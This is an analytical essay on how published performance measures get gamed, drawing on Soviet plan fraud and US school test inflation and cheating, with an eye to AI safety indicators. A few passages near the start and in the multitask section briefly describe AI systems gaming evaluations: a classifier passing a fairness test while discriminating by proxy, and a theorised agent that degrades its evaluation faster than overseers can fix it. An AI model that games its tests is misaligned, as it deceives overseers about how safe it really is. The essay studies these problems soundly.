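# Gaming of Published Performance Measures and What It Predicts for AI Safety Indicators

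## Campbell's law and the ways a watched measure is gamed

A performance indicator is a published figure or grade that people take as a sign of something harder to observe, such as a test score for learning, a crime rate for public safety, or a waiting time for the quality of a hospital. Once budgets, jobs or reputations depend on the indicator, the people whose work it describes have a reason to improve it, and they can sometimes do so without doing the work better. Gaming means improving an indicator without a matching improvement in what it stands for, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. This raises the question of whether published AI safety indicators will stay informative if regulators and the public use them to judge competing developers.

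Several kinds of AI indicator already exist. Capability leaderboards rank models by skill, and safety benchmarks use fixed sets of tasks to score how safely a model behaves. Developers publish their own test results for each new model in a system card. Frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, also publish safety frameworks that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Outside groups grade AI companies, and incident reports record what went wrong in use.

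Writers on AI governance already expect safety measures to be gamed. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for a global standard on high-risk AI, calls metric gaming a central vulnerability of existing safety regimes, because a benchmark that becomes a compliance target rewards passing the test over being safe. But its examples are algorithms: a classifier tuned to pass a fairness test while it still discriminates by proxy, or a clinical model that optimises predicted costs instead of patients' outcomes. They don't show how a company behaves when it has a public score to protect. The evidence on that comes mostly from older institutions and the social scientists who studied them.

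### Campbell's two claims

Discussions of Campbell's law usually start with *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper by the American social psychologist Donald Campbell. He wanted governments to test their programmes much as scientists test hypotheses, and most of the paper is about how to design such tests. Late in the paper, he compares indicators that have become a regular part of political decisions to votes in an election. He proposes that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

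Campbell's "pessimistic laws" describe two effects of chasing a number: the number becomes a worse guide to the thing it stands for, and the work itself gets worse. Either can happen largely without the other. A police force that records burglaries as lesser offences makes the crime rate less accurate but has little effect on crime itself. In an employment office that Campbell describes, managers rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, and staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place. The people who most needed help could go without it even if every recorded placement was real.

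In Campbell's account of the Vietnam War, both kinds of damage occur together. American and South Vietnamese estimates of enemy casualties had been unverifiable and implausibly large, so officials replaced them with a "body count" of the dead left on the battlefield, which was meant to be conservative and checkable. Commanders then used it to rate battalions, and having bodies to count became a military goal in itself. Campbell even explains the My Lai massacre this way, though his evidence is too weak to support that claim. The case is still instructive because the body count was itself a reform intended to fix a bad indicator.

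Campbell called the evidence for his law "predominantly anecdotal". His main example compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. People distrusted the votes, despite elaborate precautions around the count, and trusted the census, which had few. Campbell thought they were right, even though the census missed many young Black men. He believed the difference arose because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for much. The comparison covers only one city, however, and elections differ from censuses in other ways. Campbell also named an exception, the cost-of-living index, which governments used for decisions but which he thought relatively immune to distortion. The law is therefore best read as a tendency whose strength depends on who collects the figure and how. Campbell hoped that outside evaluators and the use of several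 imperfect indicators together would weaken it.

### Goodhart's remark and Strathern's sentence

Goodhart's law, which many writers treat as the same idea as Campbell's law, began as a remark about monetary policy. In *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that central banks in the early 1970s began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money supply that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a property boom and bust explained some of this, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of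 control. He describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.

Part of what Goodhart saw can happen without anyone changing their behaviour. The measure with the steadiest past record probably owes part of that record to luck, which does not last. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates such "regressional" failures from "adversarial" ones, in which somebody exploits the measure. But Goodhart also had behaviour in mind, including that of the authorities. He notes that authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, and may not intervene when they see the organisations they regulate manipulating the result.

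The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her article about the auditing of British universities. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, trace it through her to earlier work by Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less and less between students as more of them are expected to get one. That can happen without any gaming, because most candidates pass.

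The mix-up also appears in writing on AI. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, gives Strathern's sentence as Goodhart's law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes that outsiders verify developers' safety claims, defines the law as the tendency of actors to optimise for compliance targets instead of the outcomes behind them. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that the term may have been stretched until it is ambiguous, and add that Campbell's law arguably came first. The difference matters in practice because Goodhart's remark is about a statistical relationship failing, and a regulator could respond to that by finding a better statistic. Campbell's law adds that the work may suffer too, which a better statistic does not by itself undo.

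### Forms of gaming

People game indicators in a fairly small number of ways, and the same ones recur in very different institutions.

- Effort shifting moves work from what is not measured to what is. A machinist on piece rates turns out more parts and stops looking after the machine.
- Reclassification moves an event into a category that the indicator does not count. A ministry arranges the financing of a new building so that the cost falls outside "public spending".
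- Selection means choosing which cases enter the count. Campbell had heard rumours of remedial teaching programmes that took only the pupils with the lowest scores on a first test, some of whom would have done better on a second test anyway.
- Threshold effects appear when effort or reporting concentrates on cases near a pass mark. A hospital whose patients wait well under the limit lets the waits lengthen until they are just inside it.
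- Ratchet effects come from holding back good results because they will raise the next target. A factory director who could beat the plan by a quarter beats it by a twentieth.
- Fabrication is plain invention. A clinic records appointments that never took place.

Hood and Piotrowska exclude fabrication from "gaming", which they reserve for conduct that exploits vague categories without clearly breaking the law. They compare the difference to that between tax evasion and tax avoidance. The distinction suits a study of officials' conduct, but it is less useful to someone who only wants to know how far to trust a published number, since an invented figure and an ingeniously classified one can mislead equally. For an auditor, it is more useful to distinguish changing the record from changing the work. Checking the files may expose invented appointments or a misfiled cost, but it will not expose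 effort shifting, because every entry in the files is true.

The political scientist Christopher Hood uses a shorter list, drawn from studies of Soviet planning. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) names three types of gaming: ratchet effects, threshold effects and output distortions. Output distortion, which is much the same as effort shifting, means meeting targets at the expense of important things that nobody measures. The stock example is the Soviet nail factory that made only its heaviest nails when planners counted weight. In *Gaming in targetworld* (2006), Hood identified all three types in the system of targets that Tony Blair's government introduced for British public services in 1998.

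Whoever sets the targets faces a trade-off, because reducing the threshold effect makes the ratchet effect worse, and vice versa. Bevan and Hood point out that a single target for everyone gives the best performers a reason to slip back towards it, which is the threshold effect. Setting each organisation a target based on its own past results removes that reason, but then a good year brings a harder target, so managers learn to avoid doing too well, which is the ratchet effect.

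Bevan and Hood also describe how little the person at the centre can learn from a report that everyone has met the target. Performance may be good throughout, or good where it is measured and unacceptable elsewhere. The organisation may have hit the target by means that defeat its purpose, or missed it and manipulated the data. The centre cannot distinguish these four cases unless it knows how many of the people reporting to it are inclined to game. That number can change, and Bevan and Hood think that even a service staffed mostly by honest people may drift towards gaming as they learn that candid reporting puts them at a disadvantage to less candid colleagues.

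### The multitask model

Campbell and Goodhart observed a pattern but did not derive it from a theory. The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom supplied a mechanism in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a principal, such as an employer, hires an agent who divides effort among several tasks. The principal sees only imperfect signals of what the agent did, and for some tasks may see nothing. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. In the older theory, which had a single task, a higher rate led the agent to work more but also exposed the agent to more risk. With several tasks, the rate also affects how the agent divides attention among them.

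When the principal can measure only one of two tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best incentive rate has the numerator B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes further effort on the other more costly to the agent, and C₂₂ is how quickly further effort on the unmeasured task becomes more costly as the agent does more of it. The denominator grows with the noise in the signal and the agent's dislike of risk. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the best rate falls, possibly to zero or below. If doing one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the principal should reward the measured task more strongly than its own value would suggest. Much of the disagreement about testing in schools is about the sign of C₁₂, that is, whether drilling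 basic skills crowds out harder thinking or prepares pupils for it.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a builder renovating a house, the owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and without care the job is worth nothing. The two economists prove that if punctuality and care draw on the same pool of attention, the best contract of this type pays a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality. Any bonus, however small, would lead the builder to focus entirely on finishing on time. Under a flat fee, the builder is indifferent about how to divide the time and so is willing to do as the owner asks. The argument also relies on an explicit assumption that people will do a certain amount of good work without any reward for it.

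Nobody sets the reward for a published indicator the way an employer sets a wage. Customers, journalists and legislators reward it as they please, so a regulator who concludes that it deserves no weight cannot reduce the reward to zero. The model also takes the measuring system as given. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls this case the "Goodhart regime" and conjectures a "Campbell regime" beyond it, where a capable agent can degrade the evaluation faster than the principal can improve it. The conjecture is unproved and concerns AI agents, not companies, but a developer that designs, runs and publishes its own safety tests has more influence over the measurement than a teacher or a builder does.

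To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose an organisation has 100 hours to divide between measured work, m, and unmeasured work, u. Its true performance is √m + √u, so both kinds of work matter equally and each has diminishing returns. Its published score is only √m.

| Hours on measured work | Hours on unmeasured work | Published score | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
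| 75 | 25 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 150 | 50 | 12.2 | 19.3 |
| 200 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

With no pressure on the score, the organisation does best by splitting its 100 hours evenly between measured and unmeasured work. If the score starts to matter and the organisation puts all 100 hours into measured work, the score rises by 41% and true performance falls by 29%. Moving to only 75 hours of measured work and 25 of unmeasured work raises the score by 22% and lowers true performance by only about 3%, so a little gaming may do little harm.

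The main argument for targets is that pressure can also make people work harder. Suppose the organisation responds by finding 200 hours and puts 150 of them into measured work. The share going to unmeasured work halves, as in a textbook distortion, but the number of hours does not, and both the score and performance rise, to 12.2 and 19.3 respectively. Evidence that a target skewed the work is therefore not enough to show that it did harm.

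In the last row, an organisation that puts all 200 hours into measured work scores 14.1. A reader who sees only the published scores would rank it above the organisation that scored 12.2, although its true performance is about a quarter lower and no better than it was before anyone watched the score.

A target can both raise effort and divert it. Because the score goes up either way, the indicator cannot show which effect was larger. Finding out requires a second measure of the same thing, collected by someone else and with no reward or penalty attached. Where one exists, researchers can compare its change with the official figure's improvement over the same period.

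## Soviet plan targets

For about sixty years the Soviet Union ran its factories and farms on numerical targets. Pay and careers depended on figures that managers reported themselves. Historians can now read what investigators found when they checked those figures, so this case shows how managers altered both their reports and their work.

### How a plan worked

*Forging Success* (2010), the economic historian Mark Harrison's study of false accounting by Soviet managers, describes how plan targets were set. The Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, set priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, which ministries and local authorities then divided among factories, farms and offices. Industrial quotas were usually set in rubles at fixed plan prices, while quotas for food and timber were set by weight or volume.

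A director whose factory fell even one percentage point short of its monthly plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, and in some cases as much as 200%. Harrison takes these figures from *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), for which the economist Joseph Berliner questioned emigrants. Other managers at the factory shared the gain, so they also had a reason to want the plan met.

Stalin gave the job of checking to a small group of agencies responsible for planning, statistics, party discipline and policing. Buyers also provided a check without anyone organising it. A factory waiting for steel knew whether the steel had arrived, and might miss its own target without it. The buyer was close to an independent second measure, but not fully independent because it also had a plan to meet.

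### Weight, number and value

Campbell points out that weight, number and value had all summarised a factory's output well enough before planners set them as targets. Factories then chose products to suit the measure. A factory with a target in tons favoured its heaviest product, and one with a target in pieces favoured the product that was easiest to make. A factory with a target in money would tool up for a single product to avoid interruptions from switching between products.

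The economist Alec Nove described distortions like these in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958), and his later history of the Soviet economy gives examples. Factories made steel sheet too heavy because their plan was in tons and an order for thin sheet could put the target at risk. Lorries made useless journeys to add ton-kilometres. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories made heavy chandeliers to meet plans in tons and oversized sofas to meet plans in rubles.

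Soviet planners measured output in rubles because they could not keep track of tens of thousands of separate products. They valued it at the "unchanged prices of 1926/27" so that factories could not meet their plans by charging more. In *Prices, Planners, and Producers* (1998), Harrison shows how managers got around this. A product introduced in 1935 had no 1926/27 price, so somebody had to invent one, and producers pressed for a high one. A factory with a generously priced new model could then report more output without making more goods. Planners had already faced this problem with their previous base year, 1913. One commentator complained of having to estimate what products invented later would have cost to make in 1913.

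The nail factory is the most famous example and one of the worst documented. Campbell mentions nails only in brackets, to illustrate his general point. He credits the underlying research to Berliner and another economist, David Granick, and names no factory. *Krokodil*, the leading satirical journal according to *Satirizing Censorship in Early Soviet Culture* (Tarasova, 2025), printed a cartoon, apparently in 1954, of a single giant nail. A worker asks who needs it, and the boss replies that this doesn't matter, because they have fulfilled the plan at a stroke. In 1957 the American magazine *Newsweek* described a factory at Kuibyshev, on the Volga, that made only small nails when its plan was set by number, only large ones when it was set by weight, and never medium ones. This account is specific, but it appeared three years after the cartoon and may be the same joke retold. It is safest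 to treat the story as satire of a real practice, for which steel sheet and chandeliers are better evidence.

Even the better evidence cannot show how common the practice was. Granick says in *The Red Executive* (1961) that his earlier book relied on Soviet industrial newspapers and trade magazines, and censors chose what these publications printed. The emigrants Berliner interviewed often knew of events only secondhand.

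### The ratchet effect

To see why a director might hold back output, suppose a factory can make 110 units a year and its first annual plan is 100. Planners set each later plan at the previous year's result, unless that would lower it. The director's bonus, using invented rates, is 30% of salary for meeting the plan plus 1% for each unit above it. In the third year a supplier fails, and the factory can make only 105 units.

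| Year | Most the factory can make | Flat out: plan | Flat out: output | Flat out: bonus | Holding back: plan | Holding back: output | Holding back: bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 110 | 40% | 100 | 101 | 31% |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 30% | 101 | 102 | 31% |
| 3 | 105 | 110 | 105 | 0% | 102 | 103 | 31% |
| Total | 325 | | 325 | 70% | | 306 | 93% |

The director who reports 101 in the first year earns more over three years than the one who reports 110, and the country gets 19 fewer units. The cautious director earns more only because the supplier fails. Without that failure, the director who works at full capacity would collect 100% of a year's salary over the three years, and the cautious one 93%. Over ten years without a failure, the two would collect the same amount, though the cautious director would have worked less hard.

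In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled this choice over many periods, with the director weighing a reward now against harder targets later. In a simple case without the lump-sum bonus, pay rises or falls by b for each unit above or below the target. Planners add a share λ of any overshoot to the next target, and the director discounts future pay at a rate r. One extra unit then earns b today but reduces later pay by a present value of b × λ/(r + λ), leaving a net gain of b × r/(r + λ).

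If planners add the whole overshoot to the next target (λ = 1) and the director discounts the future at 10% a year, an extra unit is worth only 9% of its face value. If they add half the overshoot, it is worth 17%. For a director who gives next year half the weight of this one (r = 1), it is worth 50% even at λ = 1. The ratchet effect therefore weakens when planners raise targets less after good results, or when managers expect to leave or fear for their future. To model the late 1930s, when managers could face the death penalty, Granick (1978) assumed that they discounted future earnings more heavily than managers did after the war. He called his assumptions "very strong and unrealistic".

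Later research suggests that the ratchet effect is less automatic than the Soviet anecdotes imply. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (Bain, Miller and colleagues) showed that managers with a fixed bonus and a reward for overfulfilment would hide capacity only under certain conditions. In the experiments in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), participants held back substantially, but they nearly stopped doing so once the researchers introduced labour market competition. *The Ratchet Effect*, which used annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that targets rose after a good year but that managers then thought them easier to reach. This finding was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. Soviet planners could raise a quota without warning, so directors had little reason to expect restraint from them.

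In 16 cases of false reporting, Harrison's archives record the result that the manager claimed. No claim was below 100% of the plan, and the median was 100.9%. These managers were inventing output and could have reported any figure. Their claims are close to what the ratchet predicts, since a much higher result could have raised their next target. Fear of exposure would also have kept the claims modest.

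### Output that existed only on paper

Russians called such inventions *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Harrison studied them through two sets of records. The first consists of 59 trial summaries from a crackdown that followed a secret decree of July 1946. The second consists of 101 cases of alleged plan fraud from 1943 to 1962, held in the files of the party control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. Investigators considered 88 of these cases proven.

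Emigrants had told earlier researchers that small deceptions were everywhere and large ones were too dangerous to try, but the files contain many large ones. In cases with a recorded figure, the average fraud covered 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party investigations. Officials probably picked out the more serious cases, so these averages are a poor guide to fraud at an ordinary factory. Harrison thinks a far larger number of small frauds never reached the files.

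Some managers counted the next month's output toward the current month's plan. On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had fulfilled its August plan, which it actually completed on 15 September. By the end of September it was 44% short of that month's plan. The provincial party secretary knew, and told the director to make up the difference by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3% of the September plan. The minister then congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition. Workers who knew the truth began to grumble, which is probably how the scheme was exposed.

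Other managers delivered goods unfit for use. In the last days of 1960, city leaders in Chelyabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although the buildings lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof.

The most elaborate schemes were in the countryside. In November 1960, farms in Ovruch, Ukraine, were short of potatoes, so the state buyer gave them receipts for 2,000 tons for delivery in spring and paid them 680,000 rubles. By spring the potatoes were gone, and the farms "bought back" the missing crop at the retail price, for 1.4 million rubles. On paper, the farms had met their plan and the buyer had bought and resold 2,000 tons at the proper margin. But the farms had lost 720,000 rubles, and the eastern cities expecting the potatoes did not get them. In a variant Harrison calls the carousel, farm agents from one district near Moscow bought dairy products in city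 shops and sold them to the state again, so the same butter counted twice.

Nearly all these schemes needed the buyer to keep quiet, and many needed officials to keep quiet too. The average party investigation involved five people, and the average rural scheme more than twelve. Only six of the 59 trials had three to five defendants. Harrison infers that groups of about that size were best at staying hidden, because they were large enough to cover for one another but small enough to avoid falling out. The inference is clever, but nobody can check it directly because it relies on missing cases.

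Punishment was harsh for short periods but otherwise light enough that a manager could reasonably expect to get away with fraud. In the first four months of the 1946–47 campaign, courts convicted 242 of the 249 people they tried and sent most of them to prison. They imposed four death sentences over the whole campaign. In ordinary times, four out of five party cases ended in a transfer to another post or something milder. Investigators considered prosecution in only about one case in seven, and Harrison found no relation between the size of a fraud and the penalty.

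### Why superiors accepted false figures

Regional party secretaries earned promotion by reporting that their region's factories and farms had met their plans. Exposing a false report would have turned a success into a failure on the secretary's own record. In Harrison's sample of party investigations, local party, local government and ministry officials above the supplier made up about 20% of the accused, compared with about 6% in his sample of trials. The samples differ in other ways, but the gap fits his finding that courts rarely tried superiors who had known of a fraud.

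Self-interest was only part of the reason. Directors had to break some rules to meet any plan, so their superiors could not easily tell a loyal rule-breaker from a dishonest one. Experienced managers were also scarce. Sometimes the plan was impossible, and nobody wanted to tell the leadership. Whistle-blowers mostly complained about colleagues and immediate bosses, who were well placed to retaliate.

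All of this happened in the province of Ryazan, south-east of Moscow. In December 1958 Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which meant raising national deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in Ryazan, made extravagant promises. Khrushchev endorsed them in public, and other regions followed. Reported deliveries rose sharply. Farmers slaughtered breeding stock and even horses, officials counted deliveries that had not yet taken place, and provinces passed the same meat around to be counted again. This worked only while a few provinces did it, because they could not all buy their meat from one another.

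Ryazan's collective farms had to pay the bills. On 1 October 1960 they had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and owed 350.2 million, according to the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, whom Harrison quotes. Many farms could not pay their workers, who stopped turning up. The affair became a national scandal in January 1961. Larionov shot himself, other regional leaders lost their standing, and the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting. Khrushchev had staked his reputation on the figures, and his colleagues still held it against him when they removed him in 1964.

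Harrison argues that lying was better than meeting the pledge with real meat, which would have required even more slaughter and left consumers worse off later. This is plausible for a target as unrealistic as Khrushchev's, but Ryazan slaughtered too many animals as well as lying, and the false figures delayed any admission that the target was impossible.

### Growth under the plan

By official figures, Soviet national income grew more than eightfold between 1928 and 1950, and industrial production more than elevenfold. Most Western observers suspected exaggeration, because the "unchanged" prices used to value output hid inflation in new products. False reports are a separate problem and may have mattered less. Nove argued that if managers exaggerated equally every year, the reported level of output would be too high but the growth rate would be right. For example, if a factory always overstates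 its output by 10%, its reported output still doubles when its real output doubles. Harrison found that cheating came in waves, so figures for single years are unreliable. He still considers fraud an unlikely source of bias in long-run growth figures, partly because many schemes only moved output from one month to the next.

Much of the growth was real, although the official multiples are not credible. By the late 1950s some Western economists expected the Soviet economy to catch up with the American one within a few decades. It is harder to say how much of the growth the targets caused, because the state was also putting large resources into heavy industry. Harrison's account of the planners' strategy suggests that targets did increase effort. Planners could not stop evasion, but they could make each form of it less attractive, until managers were better off producing something. The Chelyabinsk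 factory, for example, reported its tanks two weeks early, but it did build them. Bevan and Hood, who compare English health targets with the Soviet system, also credit that system with early success. They cite Berliner on its lasting problem, a neglect of quality that persisted from Stalin to Gorbachev.

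## School tests with consequences attached

Most of the figures available to Soviet planners came from people who had targets to meet. Schools offer better evidence because pupils often take a second test in the same subject with no reward or penalty attached. Researchers can compare the two sets of scores to estimate how much of an improvement was real.

An early scandal in Texarkana, on the border between Texas and Arkansas, shows why the comparison is needed. Around 1970 the schools there hired private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to each child's gain on an achievement test. In the first results, according to Education Week (1999), pupils gained an average of more than two grade levels in reading and one in maths after 48 hours of teaching. An outside evaluator then found that the contractors were teaching the answers to specific questions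 on the final test. Campbell, who used the case to illustrate his law, records that the contractors defended themselves by saying they had achieved the agreed goal, a higher score on that one test. Most people thought this scandalous, but Campbell adds that people still disagreed about whether a contractor could drill children on similar questions from other tests. Much of the later dispute about school testing concerns practices like this.

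The contractor lost the job, but 18 cities went on to try the same kind of contract. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that nobody had monitored the experiment's control groups or coordinated the length of the teaching periods, which made the results hard to interpret. Payment by results has recently come back. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *Proof Points* (2026) describes the first independent evaluation, a study of eight districts by the research organisation WestEd. WestEd found measurable gains in three of the four programmes it analysed rigorously, but could not tell whether the contracts or the Center's support for the districts had produced them.

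### Score inflation

Scores are inflated when they rise by more than pupils' knowledge of the subject. This can happen without cheating, because a test contains only a sample of what pupils should know. NAS (2011), a review of school incentives from the US National Academy of Sciences, gives the example of a maths test that covers three-quarters of the eighth-grade curriculum. The untested quarter is usually the more demanding material, for which good questions are harder to write. If teachers move time from the untested quarter to the tested material, scores go up while knowledge of the untested quarter stays the same or declines. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift in effort.

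Coaching can also inflate scores within the part of the subject that the test covers. A pupil who memorises the two sets of triangle sides that usually appear in questions on Pythagoras can answer those questions without learning the theorem. The researcher Daniel Koretz pointed out in Education Week (2008) that this kind of coaching depends on the test being predictable. Tests usually are, because their content and style change little from year to year.

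If a gain is real, it should also appear on a different test of the same subject. In the United States, researchers usually compare state tests with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to a sample of pupils in each state. Schools face no direct penalty for their NAEP results, and classroom teachers do not run the test. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover more of the subject.

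*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied a large, poor, urban district and used a test it had recently abandoned as the comparison. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and then switched to another. Third-graders' maths scores dropped by about half a school year when the new test arrived and recovered over the next few years, so the published record showed a district making good progress. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The typical school scored about four months of schooling lower than it had on the same test in 1986. The clearest comparison comes from pupils who took both tests in 1990. Their median maths score was at the 67th percentile nationally on the test that counted and at the 51st on the one that no longer did.

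Low effort on a test without consequences cannot explain a gap of 16 percentile points. The team gave another group of children a fresh version of the district's current test, also without consequences, a few weeks after the official one, and their scores came within two percentile points of the official results. A third test, which covered the same content with more open-ended questions, produced a gap of 15 points in maths and seven in reading, after the researchers used trials in two other districts to adjust for the harder question types. Results for reading were less consistent, and in one comparison the difference almost disappeared.

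Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, complains in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the theory of score inflation relies heavily on a single experiment in an unidentified district with unidentified tests. This is a fair complaint, since nobody outside the team can repeat the study. But the secrecy was a condition of getting any data. Many districts refused to take part, and one main site withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being named. An independent measure may need the consent of the organisation it could embarrass.

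### Kentucky and Texas

Later studies compared test results in named states with NAEP results. Kentucky introduced a new testing system in 1992 and rewarded schools whose scores rose. According to Education Week (1994), schools that fell five points or more below their starting score faced the label "schools in crisis", outside managers and the loss of pupils to other schools, but officials postponed the penalties until 1996.

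Scores on Kentucky's state test rose quickly. Koretz and Sheila Barron examined the gains in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), whose findings the NAS review summarises. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-graders made very large reading gains on the state test but no matching gains on NAEP. Their NAEP maths scores improved only about a quarter as much as their state scores, and pupils in other states made similar NAEP gains without Kentucky's system. High-school gains on the state test did not show up in college admissions tests either.

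In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), more than half of the Kentucky teachers said that familiarity with the test had contributed a great deal to the early gains, and more than half said the same of practice materials. Only 16% said so of broad improvements in knowledge and skill.

Kentucky's case suggests that a better test would not solve the problem. The state had designed its test around explicit standards and partly around NAEP's framework, but even a well-designed test can be predictable, and it still leaves things out.

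Texas had an even more celebrated record, known as the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate, and scores affected how teachers and head teachers were evaluated. The state published the questions after each round, and the next year's questions looked much the same. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) measures the gains in standard deviations, a unit based on the spread of pupils' scores, so that different tests can be compared. For scale, it cites a gain of about 0.25 standard deviations from smaller classes in Tennessee.

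Fourth-grade reading scores on the Texas test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations between 1994 and 1998, depending on the group of pupils. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 to 0.15, about as much as in the rest of the country. The gap between Black and white pupils was shrinking on the state test, but on NAEP it was about twice as large and growing slightly. Part of the difference between the tests may be because the state test was too easy to measure further progress by the strongest pupils.

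Texas made real progress in fourth-grade maths. Its NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, well ahead of the national trend. Gains on the state test over a similar period were much larger, so only part of the improvement showed up on NAEP. The state test showed big gains in both maths and reading, and a reader with only those results could not have known that Texas had clearly outpaced the rest of the country in maths but not in reading.

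Klein's team also gave three other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the state tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.53. When the researchers compared school averages, the correlations between the state tests and the others were close to zero, while the other tests correlated strongly with one another, at 0.71 to 0.88. One possible explanation is that some schools coached more than others, which would leave the order of pupils within a school roughly intact but change the order of the schools. That would be a serious defect in an indicator meant to compare organisations. However, the schools came from one part of Texas, and the researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

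Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* criticised the research institute RAND for publishing this study in the same year as another that seemed to contradict it. The other study found that Texas pupils did better on NAEP than similar pupils elsewhere. Both can be right, because that study was largely about how high Texas scored, while this one was about how fast it had improved. A more basic limitation is that NAEP and a state test cover somewhat different material, so some of the gap between their results may reflect real learning that only the state test measures.

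### Altered answer sheets

Some teachers went beyond coaching and changed pupils' answers after they had finished the test. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for this in Chicago, the first large American city to adopt a comprehensive accountability system, according to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), they searched several years of answer sheets from the city's elementary schools for two signs of cheating.

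One sign was a class whose scores jumped in one year and fell back, or barely grew, in the next. Real learning tends to last, so it should not disappear when the children move to another teacher.

The other sign was an odd pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt first estimated how likely each pupil was to choose each answer, given the pupil's other scores and background. They then calculated four things for every class:

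- how improbable its most suspicious block of identical answers was, where several pupils gave the same answers to a run of consecutive questions;
- how closely the pupils' answers agreed across the whole test;
- whether that agreement was concentrated on a few questions, as it would be if a teacher had changed only part of the sheet;
- whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right, compared with other pupils who had the same total score.

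They ranked every class on each measure and combined the ranks, giving extra weight to extreme results.

A gifted teacher can produce a large gain, and children who copy from one another can produce matching answers, but there is little reason for the two signs to appear together when the teacher is honest. If they are unrelated, about 0.25% of classes should fall in the top 5% on both. Jacob and Levitt treated the excess over the expected number as cheating and estimated that serious cases occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The true share was probably higher, because the method cannot detect a teacher who gives extra time or quietly hints at answers. Cheating also increased in response to fairly small changes in incentives.

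*Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003) describes a later test of the cheating-detection method, in which Chicago retested more than a hundred classrooms under supervision. Scores fell sharply in the flagged classes. Classes with large gains and ordinary answer patterns kept most of their improvement, so the method could identify good teachers as well as dishonest ones.

In Atlanta the fabrication was organised on a larger scale. State officials noticed that an improbably large number of answers had been erased and changed from wrong to right. In 2011 Georgia's special investigators reported cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined and named 178 educators, 82 of whom had confessed. Some had met to correct answer sheets together. In 2015 a jury convicted 11 former district employees of racketeering. The district's superintendent had won a national award in 2009 for its apparent progress.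 As in the Soviet provinces, the reputations of the people in charge depended on the false figures.

### Pupils near the pass mark and pupils who miss the test

How schools respond to a test depends largely on how officials turn the scores into an indicator. If five pupils score 20, 45, 49, 60 and 85 and the pass mark is 50, the pass rate is 40%. A teacher can double it to 80% by raising the scores of the two pupils just below the mark by five points each. Raising all five pupils' scores by four points would produce twice as much total improvement, but a pass rate of only 60%.

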